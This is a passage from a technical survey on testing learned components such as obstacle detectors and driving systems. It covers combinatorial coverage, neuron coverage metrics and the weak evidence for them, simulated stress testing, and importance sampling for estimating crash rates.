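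Errors were larger than the average where they matter most, in the region where all three changes were at severity 3 or more. The training data included none of the region's 27 tests, and the largest error in the region's average was 10.9 percentage points. A random forest can only average results from its training data, so it cannot predict that three severe changes will be worse than the worst pair. The researchers warn that the tool may be wrong about a model with higher-order effects, and they recommend running some of the three-change tests when a tester suspects such effects.

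A prediction can be accurate on average and still miss the classes where a model fails. For the obstacle detector that fails in only two of its 81 classes, a tool that predicted 100% for every class would have an average error of 2.5 percentage points. In Wan and Wang's grid, questions that passed every single-change test have single scores of 100%, so multiplying those scores predicts 100% for every joint change. Qwen2.5-VL's measured average on the joint changes was 99.5%, so the prediction was off by only half a point, but it missed a failure in more than a quarter of the questions.

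Tools like this are therefore useful for directing closer testing to where the predicted score is low, but a high score is a poor reason to skip a test in a safety-critical system.

### Combinations missing from the training data

All of these experiments start from the finished model. Another approach starts from the data, on the theory that a model is more likely to fail on combinations it never saw in training. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure for this, called set-difference combinatorial coverage:

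set difference = (t-way combinations in the test data that are absent from the training data) / (t-way combinations in the test data)

The result is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the test data and 1 if they contain none of them. Despite the measure's name, a higher value is worse. The measure does not require a list of all possible combinations because it only compares two sets of data.

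Its best-known application uses satellite images of California. In *ATTL*, Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks to recognise whether a small image contained an aircraft. They had 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A network trained on the southern images was 98% accurate on held-out southern images but only 92.19% accurate on northern ones. A network trained on the northern images showed no such drop when tested on southern ones. Kuhn and colleagues observe that this seems backwards, since the larger collection produced the network that transferred worse.

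The images came with little information about conditions, so the researchers calculated twelve properties, such as the average amount of red and the variance in brightness, and divided each into three bins. Pairing each bin with the label "plane" or "no plane" gives 72 combinations. The northern images contained 67 of them, eight of which were missing from the southern images, a set difference of 12%. The southern images contained 60, only one of which was missing from the northern images, a set difference of 2%. The measure therefore correctly predicted the direction in which the network would do worse.

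Results from two directions between one pair of regions are very little evidence for a general rule. The missing pairs also cannot have caused most of the drop. Fewer than 100 northern images contained any of them, so even if the network had got all of these wrong, its accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point, but it fell by six. They are better understood as a sign of broader differences between the two regions.

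Ahamed and colleagues then added the northern images with missing combinations to the training data and compared the result with adding the same number of random northern images. They used combinations of three to five conditions, which flagged more images than pairs did. With 150 extra images there was almost no difference (94.2% against 94.1%), but with 395 the targeted images gave 96.5% and the random ones 94.9%. Part of this advantage may come from removing the chosen images from the test set, because removing unusual images makes the remaining test easier.

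### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) examined the relation more closely by training a network on upright handwritten digits and testing it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four conditions: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position on a map that a second network had learned from the images. They classed a rotated image as "covered" if every pair of its values also occurred in the upright digits, and as "uncovered" otherwise.

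| Rotation | Uncovered images (of about 10,000) | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 2,126 | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on uncovered images. A tester with too many images to label can therefore use coverage to choose the ones most likely to reveal failures.

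The same table shows that the network won't necessarily read an image correctly just because it is covered, meaning it contains no new pair. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the network misread about 2,300 covered images and about 180 uncovered ones, so roughly 93% of its errors were on covered images. The conditions described the images too coarsely to capture most of what the rotation had changed.

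Whether the measure worked depended on the choice of conditions. In initial experiments without the learned map, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because loops and ink hardly change when a digit turns. Even with the map, the overall figure in the direction used for California was uninformative. The share of pairs in the rotated digits that were missing from the upright ones stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The opposite figure, the share of pairs in the upright digits that no longer appeared in the rotated ones, rose steadily from 4% to 28%. Cody and colleagues present this second relation as evidence for the measure, but it runs in the reverse direction from the one in the aircraft experiment.

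Retraining results were also mixed. Training the network further on uncovered images alone did not improve its average accuracy at 60, 75 or 90 degrees, and mixing them into a random sample made it worse. Adding images from the same regions of the map helped, whether or not those images contained a new pair. Cody and colleagues suggest that isolated edge cases distort what the network has learned elsewhere.

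### How often a combination appears

Set-difference coverage ignores how often a combination appears in the training data. A learned model adjusts its weights through repetition, so a single example may be too little to change its behaviour, as Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out.

Suppose the obstacle detector's training data contain 10,000 images with an obstacle and 10,000 of an empty road. Fog and a dirty lens occur together in 10 of the obstacle images and 500 of the empty-road images. The pair counts as covered in both groups, but the network may well learn that a murky grey image means an empty road. Its designers would see the problem only if they compared the pair's frequencies in the two groups, which are 0.1% and 5%.

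Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) proposed such a comparison, called combination frequency differencing, in a NIST draft that the institute still listed as in development in January 2025. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) published a conference version. The method looks for combinations that are much more common in examples of one class than in the rest. They tried it on physical unclonable functions, circuits whose tiny manufacturing differences identify a chip like a fingerprint. The method found combinations of input bits that had an unusually strong influence on the output, which suggests that an attacker might be able to predict the circuit's responses. It seems promising for checking training data, but neither application shows that it predicts the failures of a camera network.

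The 2025 study tested whether uneven frequencies harm a model, and the results were more mixed than the foggy road example suggests. Making some combinations more common than others sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it. Standard measures of which features a model relies on did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it. The pilot used one public dataset and classical machine-learning algorithms, so results may differ for large neural networks. For now, a designer who finds a rare combination has a reason to test it more heavily, but cannot assume that balancing the data will solve the problem.

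### What survives of the small-t argument

For conventional software, the case for covering only small combinations is still strong. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a test set covered was a valid predictor of how many faults it found.

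The argument assumes that few conditions trigger each failure and that a test which includes those conditions will fail. The first assumption may be roughly true of learned components. Three-way tests were enough to find all five crash types in the braking experiment, and Arif and colleagues could predict the average effect of three or four changes fairly well from the effects of one or two. But Klück and colleagues still consider it an open question what strength is needed for driving functions.

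The number of conditions in a failure depends on how the tester describes them. If "light blur" and "heavy blur" are values of a single image condition, a failure that needs light blur and a certain typing error involves two conditions, and covering all pairs takes the full 400 joint tests. If kind and strength are separate conditions, 25 tests cover all pairs, but the same failure now involves four conditions, so those tests are not guaranteed to trigger it.

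The second assumption is false for learned components. The combination of changes that made Qwen2.5-VL fail on one question caused no failure on most others, because the failure also depended on image details that are not in any list of conditions. A test can therefore include a combination that causes failures elsewhere and still pass.

Covering arrays remain a sensible way to decide which classes of image to collect, provided that each class gets many images. If the detector fails on 0.5% of images in a class, a tester needs about 600 independent images of that class for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The nine-test array would therefore need about 5,400 images, compared with 48,600 for all 81 classes, but the other 72 classes would have no images.

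## Coverage measured inside a neural network

Coverage of external conditions can't reveal a condition that nobody listed, such as sun glare. In 2017 researchers began to look for measures that didn't need a list. They recorded which parts of a network the tests had exercised, much as software testers track which lines of code their tests run, hoping that unused parts would point to untested behaviour. Later experiments have mostly not supported this idea.

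### Counting active neurons

In *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), ten random inputs were enough to execute every line of code in all 15 networks tested. Pei and colleagues therefore counted neurons instead of lines. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers, x and y, and passes them through two layers of three neurons:

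```
first layer:    A = 4x + y         B = −2y             C = y − x
second layer:   D = 2A − 7B + C    E = 3A + 6B − 5C    F = −A + 4B + 9C
```

If a sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero instead. Three tests give these outputs:

| Test | x | y | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
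| 3 | 1 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.4 | 12.9 | 0 |

With a threshold of zero, test 1 covers A, C, D and F, or 67% of the neurons. Test 2 adds B and E, so the two tests together cover 100%.

DeepXplore also generated tests. It started from an image for which several networks gave the same output, then adjusted the pixels step by step to change one network's output while keeping the others the same, and to activate an inactive neuron. The difference in outputs served as the oracle, because at least one network had to be wrong. In one example, a driving network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

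### Ranges, pairs and combinations

Neuron coverage treats an output of 0.2 the same as one of 3.9. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) proposed finer measures based on the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data. One, k-multisection coverage, divides this range into k equal sections and measures the share that the tests reach. If neuron A ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is five, the three tests above reach two of its five sections. Neuron boundary coverage counts how often the tests push neurons beyond either end of their range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper end. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that were among the k most active in their layer in at least one test.

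Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, an aviation criterion which requires tests to show that each input to a decision can change the outcome on its own. Their sign-sign coverage treats a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its inputs. Two tests cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if the neuron in the earlier layer switches on or off between the tests, no other neuron in its layer does, and the neuron in the later layer also switches. Between tests 2 and 3, only A switches in the first layer, and D and F switch in the second, so these tests cover two of the nine pairs, A with D and A with F. Tests 1 and 2, which had 100% neuron coverage, cover no pairs because A, B and C all switch.

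This measure is stricter, but it isn't useful in the way MC/DC is, because an uncovered pair of neurons does not indicate a missing requirement, and deleting the pair could change the network's output for every input.

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied t-way coverage to the neurons in each layer, treating each neuron as a condition that is either on or off. Tests 1 and 2 cover 12 of the 24 pair combinations in the small network, or 50%. Large networks are much harder to cover, since a single layer of 1,000 neurons has about 166 million triples. Some combinations are also impossible, such as A, B and C all being on. In a large network it is hard to know which combinations can occur, so it is also hard to know whether tests with 80% coverage have missed any that can.

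The DeepCT tool generated tests for missing combinations on two small networks that classify handwritten digits. Up to about 10% of its tests caused a misclassification, while none of the random tests did. However, the experiment had first excluded every image that the network misclassified after random changes, so random testing was bound to do badly.

### High coverage from a few tests

Neuron coverage is easy to raise. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100% coverage, and reports that some corner-case behaviour was still undiscovered at that point. DeepXplore reached 100% on each of its digit networks from nine starting images in about seven seconds, although that figure excludes some layers whose neurons were very hard to activate.

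The coverage figure also depends heavily on the threshold. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured neuron coverage in language models, including Llama-2. The same texts covered 97% of Llama-2's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.50 and 37% at 0.75. A tester could report any of these figures, and none of them measures how often the model is wrong.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

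Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 digit images with and without the reward for switching on new neurons. In the first of three runs, the reward raised coverage from 69.4% to 70.6%, but the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. The number of disagreements also fell in the other two runs. Pei and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreements were more diverse, which matters because hundreds of near-identical failures can have one cause. But they measured diversity as the distance between each generated image and its original, a distance that also grows when an image becomes less natural.

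A later study by Harel-Canada and colleagues pointed to the same problem. It found that increasing neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and can even correlate negatively with fault detection, according to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026). Knowing that an obstacle detector fails on an image no camera would record is of little use.

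The evidence for the finer measures came largely from adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a network fail. In the DeepGauge experiments, adding 10,000 adversarial images to a test set of 10,000 ordinary ones raised one digit-recognition network's boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. DeepGauge concluded that higher coverage may mean a higher chance of detecting defects. However, adding any 10,000 new images might have raised coverage.

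Ren and colleagues separated the two explanations. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered versions that caused errors or 5,000 that did not. The table gives the average increase in boundary coverage, in percentage points.

| Type of language model | Harmless changes added | Error-causing changes added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder-only (such as Llama-2) | 21.6 | 22.1 |
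| Encoder-only (such as BERT) | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Encoder-decoder (such as T5) | 20.8 | 19.9 |

Almost all of the increase came from the texts being new. Across the measures, error-causing texts added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are far too small to show a tester which set contains the failures.

Other studies reached similar conclusions using different methods. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) calculated seven coverage measures for subsets of test inputs and compared them with the faults each subset revealed. It concluded that coverage is "not a good indicator of fault detection". *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning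 Testing* (2023) found that using coverage to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient.

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes another study, in which high neuron coverage was not associated with high rewards for networks playing the simple driving game Mountain Car. This is weaker evidence against coverage as a test measure, because the reward measures how well a network plays, not how thoroughly it has been tested.

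### Diverse tests and unusual inputs

Defenders of these measures can reply that a test set should be varied, and that neuron activity partly reflects variety. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of digit images in a network with 268 neurons, about 84 of which were active for any one image. Pairs showing the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for pairs showing different digits.

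Ren and colleagues tested this more systematically. They compared varied sets of texts with sets made by slightly altering a small sample many times. In 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks, the coverage measures ranked the sets in the expected order. In 30 of 33 cases, they also gave higher scores to sets that included a second class of text. An engineer with a million unlabelled road images and money to label only a thousand might therefore use coverage to avoid choosing similar ones.

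Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption behind the first of these rankings, which Ren and colleagues took from earlier work. Kim and colleagues chose 100 varied images from a set of 10,000 and made noisy copies of them. The copies kept most of the full set's diversity, as measured by neuron activity. This weakens the 26-of-33 result, but it is also a reason to distrust neuron activity as a measure of diversity, because a hundred road photographs with added noise would still leave out most of the situations a driver encounters.

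Coverage can also guide the search for failures. Ren and colleagues altered texts at random, and 15.9% of the altered texts fooled the model. When they kept any altered text that raised one of three coverage measures and altered it again, the share rose to 20.5%. With neuron coverage alone, it rose only to 16.0%. Part of the gain may come from altering texts repeatedly, which can take them further from the originals, rather than from coverage.

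The most plausible use of coverage measures is probably to flag unusual inputs. Surprise measures, which Kim and colleagues also describe, quantify how far a network's activity on a new input lies from its activity on the training data. Testers can use them to choose which images to label first, and engineers can use them in a runtime monitor. Neither use requires treating 90% coverage as proof of adequate testing.

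### Newer measures

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan et al., 2021) proposes NLC, a coverage measure meant to avoid thresholds. NLC adds up how much the neurons in each layer vary, both individually and together. The paper reports that NLC correlated particularly well with a test set's diversity and ability to reveal faults.

Kim and colleagues object that NLC can fall when tests are added. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, though the larger set includes both original tests. Yuan and colleagues had avoided this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the final score is 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real image sets 20 times, the lowest score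 was up to 10.42% below the highest. A single layer also supplied more than 89% of the total. NLC has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Input distribution coverage, a more promising measure from 2023, is computed from the inputs instead of the network under test. A separate network compresses each input into a few learned features, and the tester counts t-way combinations of those features. Kim and colleagues describe the measure's correlation with fault detection as strong.

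Researchers have also begun to measure coverage of internal features that are easier to interpret than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activity of many neurons as a small number of active features, some of which people can name. *Less is Enough* (2026) identifies the task-relevant features that a reference dataset activates, then calculates the share that a new dataset also activates. It uses the result to generate more diverse data for language models, not to test safety.

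For the obstacle detector, such a measure might show that no test had activated a feature for water on the lens, even if the tester had never thought of that condition. That would be an advance on counting neurons. But the measure would miss glare if the reference data contained none, and the detector might have no separate feature for glare. A test that activates the right feature can also pass without exposing a fault, as a single test in fog can.

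### Linking coverage to failures in use

Guidance from the University of York, *Verification of the learned model* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson), calls for tests that relate to meaningful aspects of the system's use. For a car, it describes robustness to weather changes as more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast. By this standard, a percentage of active neurons means very little on its own, but it could be useful in a safety argument if engineers had shown that raising it reduces failures in use.

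One way to look for such a link is to damage networks deliberately and count how many of the damaged versions a test set exposes. Kim and colleagues recommend this because there is no comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks. They also suggest comparing a series of test sets, each containing the previous one and more, to see how a measure changes as the tests get stronger. But a larger set will usually expose more faults anyway, so the comparison also needs sets of equal size.

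A more direct experiment would compare two equally expensive test sets, one chosen for internal coverage and the other for coverage of external conditions. Engineers would use each set to find and repair failures in a separate copy of the same detector, then compare the two copies on a fresh representative sample. Pei and colleagues came closest to this when they retrained three digit networks with 100 of DeepXplore's images. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. However, DeepXplore had searched for images that made the networks disagree as well as activating new neurons, so the experiment does not show that coverage caused the additional improvement.

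Engineers would also need to repeat such an experiment on several versions of the detector, because retraining can change what each neuron responds to.

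## Searching for failures in simulation

Search-based testing uses the results so far to choose each new test, so a near miss in test 3 can influence the choice of test 4. With a covering array, testers choose all the tests before they run the first one. Search-based testing can take thousands of tests, and its purpose is to produce crashes, so engineers mostly do it in simulators.

### The search loop

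Suppose the obstacle detector controls a simulated car's brakes, and a pedestrian steps into the road. The tester can vary the visibility and how far ahead of the car the pedestrian steps out. The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a scenario, at first at random.
2. Simulate it.
3. Score how close it came to a failure, for example by the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next scenario.

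With made-up numbers, a search might go like this:

| Test | Visibility | Pedestrian steps out at | Smallest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 m | 60 m | 21 m |
| 2 | 200 m | 60 m | 9 m |
| 3 | 200 m | 40 m | 2 m |
| 4 | 150 m | 40 m | 0 m (collision) |

The first three tests all pass, so pass-or-fail results alone would give the search no direction. The shrinking gap does.

Evolutionary search runs this loop on a group of scenarios at once. It keeps those with the smallest gaps, combines the visibility in one with the pedestrian's distance in another, slightly changes some values at random, and repeats. It can find many crashes but few types of crash, as in Klück and colleagues' braking experiment.

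The method depends heavily on the score used to guide the search. If the detector recognises pedestrians perfectly until the sun reaches a particular angle, the gap stays the same up to the first collision, so it cannot guide the search towards that failure. The detector's confidence may be a better guide, since it could fall from 0.95 to 0.55 before the detector first misses a pedestrian.

### Falsification and adaptive stress testing

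Falsification searches for a violation of a requirement written in a formal language. For example, the requirement might be that the gap between car and pedestrian always stays above 1 metre. A program can turn this into a number called robustness, which here is the smallest gap during the simulation minus 1 metre. A smallest gap of 3 metres gives +2, and one of 0.4 metres gives −0.6. A negative value means the car broke the requirement. If the car has to meet two requirements, the robustness is the lower of the two values. An optimiser then looks for the scenario with the lowest robustness.

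Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that falsification can handle much larger systems than formal proof can, but generally cannot show that a system has no failures. It can also find failures that hardly matter, such as a collision with an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no obstacle detector could prevent. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely path to a failure.

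Their simulator moves forward in steps. At each step an adversary program picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another driver's manoeuvre, and a model of the environment supplies its probability (strictly, its probability density). The adversary tries to maximise

p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T)

over all sequences of disturbances that end in a failure. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it repeats the simulation many times and adjusts its choices to earn more reward. Each disturbance earns the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely ones cost more, and adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A run that ends in a failure earns a bonus. Any other run incurs a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed.

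Lee and colleagues searched for failures in simulations of prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The search varied the pilots' manoeuvres, and a failure was two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found 18 near-collisions. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. Nobody knows whether near-collisions were impossible in the other 82 encounters or the search missed them.

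In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded to the first advisory, so climbing or descending as advised brought them closer together. Others needed one aircraft to accelerate suddenly towards the other. The model probably made these seem more likely than they are, because the simulator left out the traffic alert that real pilots get first. "Most likely failure" means most likely according to the model of the disturbances.

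The same method can compare two versions of a system by searching for encounters in which one fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting situations in each direction and found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with its predecessor, TCAS. Such a search should suit learned components well, because retraining can break something that used to work.

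Researchers soon applied adaptive stress testing to cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a neural-network adversary found failures more efficiently than the tree search used for the aircraft, and that the failures it found were more likely to occur.

### Why the share of failures found is not a failure rate

In simulated searches for failures of ACAS X, an adversary given 2,000 attempts per starting situation caused a near-collision in 18% of those situations. This percentage does not measure how often ACAS X fails in ordinary encounters. In about six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

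A better adversary raises the share of failures even if the system under test stays the same. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes a generator of dangerous traffic that raised the simulated collision rate from 1.7% to 20% in one comparison and from 4.5% to 7.9% in another. These figures measure how well the generator causes collisions. To estimate how often the car would crash in real traffic, a tester also needs to know how much more often each situation occurs in the generated traffic than in real traffic.

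### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes this correction. The tester deliberately oversamples dangerous scenarios, then gives each failure a weight that undoes the oversampling. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) the probability with which the tester picks it. I(x) is 1 if the component fails and 0 if it passes. After n tests,

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

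Suppose that one in every 1,000 real encounters with a pedestrian happens in dense fog, and that the tester runs half of the tests in dense fog:

| | Share of real encounters | Share of tests | Weight of a failure | True miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense fog | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 20% |
| Everything else | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0.01% |

The true failure probability is 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 3 in 10,000. A set of 1,000 tests drawn from real use has a 74% chance of producing no misses. The oversampled tests produce about 100 misses in fog and usually none elsewhere. The raw miss rate is 10%, but weighting each miss by 0.002 gives an estimate of 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 2 in 10,000.

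That is far closer to the truth, but it is a third too low because it misses the failures outside fog. 500 tests have only about a 5% chance of including one of these failures. If they do, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to 22 in 10,000. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over many repetitions is right, but about 95 testers in 100 would get an estimate that is too low, and the rest would get one that is far too high. The 100 misses in fog would also make the low estimate look precise.

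If the tester runs only fog tests, the tests miss the other failures and the average is wrong. The formula requires q(x) to be above zero for every scenario that can both occur and cause a failure. This is hard to guarantee for a learned component because nobody knows all the conditions that make it fail.

### Faster crash-rate estimates for automated cars

In the best-known application to driving, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the traffic around a simulated car. The surrounding vehicles drive naturally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability that the network has learned. The network learns almost nothing from moments without danger, so Feng and colleagues removed them from its training data, which left less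 than 1% of the time steps in the basic experiment.

In that experiment, the car drove 400 metres of two-lane highway per test. It crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million tests in natural traffic and in 3.21 of every 1,000 in the adversarial traffic, about 20,000 times as often. The weighted estimate agreed with the natural rate to within the precision of the experiment.

Feng and colleagues compared how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Plain random testing needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision, which takes 190 million tests at the natural crash rate. Testing with adversarial traffic took 91,000 tests on average, about 2,100 times fewer. In other simulated highway settings, with two or three lanes and drives of up to 25 kilometres, it reduced the number of tests by a factor of about 940 to 2,300.

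One of their experiments also shows how a sampling scheme can go wrong. When the network learned from traffic that it was itself controlling, the resulting test environment underestimated the true crash rate, even though the raw crash rate had risen during training. A tester who judged schemes by how many crashes they produced would have chosen the worse one.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that plain testing would have taken more than 20 million tests on each. These reductions of more than 100,000-fold are less certain than those from simulation, because nobody could run the plain tests for comparison. Also, with so few tests, an estimate can look precise because a rare failure with a large weight has not yet appeared.

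The experiments varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather, so they do not show how often an obstacle detector fails in fog. Feng and colleagues suggest adding weather by collecting large amounts of natural driving data. The tester would need to know how often each kind of weather occurs and in which kinds the detector performs poorly.

The same research group has since proposed an independent safety test based on the method, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). At each moment, they look for the surrounding vehicle that could most easily cause a crash. They rank each possible manoeuvre by its natural probability multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash, which they estimate using a model of a human driver in place of the automated car. This is efficient if the car fails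 in the situations where a human driver would. If it fails in situations people find easy, the test could rarely sample those failures, like the misses outside fog in the example.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimates 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. In separate tests of 14 driving skills, the system passed six. When a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of tests. The search also revealed that the system stopped unexpectedly and could not get through certain roundabouts, problems its developers then fixed. The researchers caution that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, and they limited the operating conditions to daytime with sunny or cloudy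 weather.

Other recent work uses generative models to produce dangerous traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes methods in which large language models write collision trajectories, and presents a simulator that retrieves real crashes resembling the current scene as a guide. This should make the failures more realistic, but a tester still can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing p and q.

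### ComOpT: covering arrays with local search

*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) combines combinatorial testing with a local search to find varied failures. It first chooses broad scenarios, such as a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain, that together cover as many pairs of values as possible. For each scenario, it finds a matching place on the map and fills in the details.

If the car drives through without trouble, ComOpT adds another vehicle aimed at a point on the car's path. If the car reaches that point after 6 seconds and the new vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, ComOpT starts the new vehicle about 60 metres away from the point. It then moves the starting position further back if the vehicle arrives much too early, or closer if it arrives too late. If the car reacts with a new manoeuvre, such as changing lanes to the left, ComOpT picks new points along the new path.

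Li and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulated part of San Francisco:

| | Scenarios | With any problem | With a collision or near-collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before local search | 45 | 39 | 5 |
| Generated by local search | 273 | 243 | 130 |

The share of scenarios with a collision or near-collision rose from 11% to 48%. Some of these events may not reveal faults in Apollo, because the new vehicles were on course to hit the car and even a good driver might not have avoided them all. Li and colleagues did not compare their search with vehicles added at random. The simulator gave Apollo the correct position of every object, so the results apply to its planning and control, not its obstacle detection.

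The local search probably contributed more to finding collisions than the coverage did. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, planted faults in a simulated car and tested it at a T-junction. They used twelve traffic situations and eight environmental conditions with six values each, giving about 20 million combinations. Tests that favoured the least-used values triggered about as many faults as random tests, though Tahir and Alexander found the former more informative about the car's weaknesses in edge cases.

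### Defect-based testing

Testers can also aim at weaknesses that learned components are known to have. In conventional software, defect-based testing starts from a list of common errors, such as division by zero, and looks for inputs that would expose them. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, adapted this to image data:

1. Choose a measure of data quality and name the kind of defect it can reveal. Pairwise coverage, for example, can reveal missing weather conditions.
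2. Apply the measure to the test images. If the result is below the target, add new images.
3. Check whether the component does worse on the new images. If it does, they are good tests.
4. Repeat with another measure, to look for another kind of defect.

In Sahu and Carlan's first case, a network that recognises stop signs missed 3.33% of them in the original images. None of these images showed snow, and when Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow, the network missed 32.6%. In the second case, a network marked railway tracks in photographs. The test images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, but the labels did not include fog. Artificial fog lowered the overlap between the marked and the actual track from 58% to 44%.

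The third step has a weakness, because a test counts as good if the component does badly on it, and any component does badly on an image that is distorted enough. Sahu and Carlan also generated images to activate combinations of neurons that the original tests had missed, and the network missed 98.33% of the stop signs in them. A miss rate this high could mean that the signs were no longer recognisable. A person should check that the object is still recognisable before counting a miss as a defect.

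### Whether simulated failures are real

A simulator can show a failure that would not happen on the road, or miss one that would. Checking a false failure takes time but is easy, because engineers can repeat the scenario with real hardware. They can't check a missed failure this way, because the simulator has given them no failing scenario to repeat.

ComOpT ran into the first problem. Some of Apollo's failures occurred because the simulator's map did not match the one stored in Apollo. These failures would indicate a real defect only if the car's map were wrong in the same way.

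The most direct check would be to repeat a set of simulated failures and passes with real sensors and count how many results agree. These studies offer less direct evidence. Liu and colleagues found 2.93 crashes per million miles in their simulated human traffic, against 3.00 in Michigan crash records. But they had tuned the simulated drivers' errors to match real crash statistics, which explains some of the agreement. The comparison also covers only how often human drivers crash, and a simulator could match that rate and still produce unrealistic camera images.

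Results do not even transfer reliably from one simulated setup to another. In *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Ali converted more than 32,000 road scenarios to run in a different simulator. The conversion preserved the shape of the roads almost perfectly, but the passes and failures differed substantially when different driving models drove them. A scenario that one system fails is therefore a good candidate for testing another system, though the second system may not fail it.

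No test environment is right for everything, so engineers have to decide which scenarios to run where. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues automate part of this decision in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025). They rate each environment from 1 to 3 on four properties: how well it protects people from harm, how complex a test it can run, how realistic its surroundings are, and how closely the tested system resembles the real one. A program then compares these ratings with each test's requirements.

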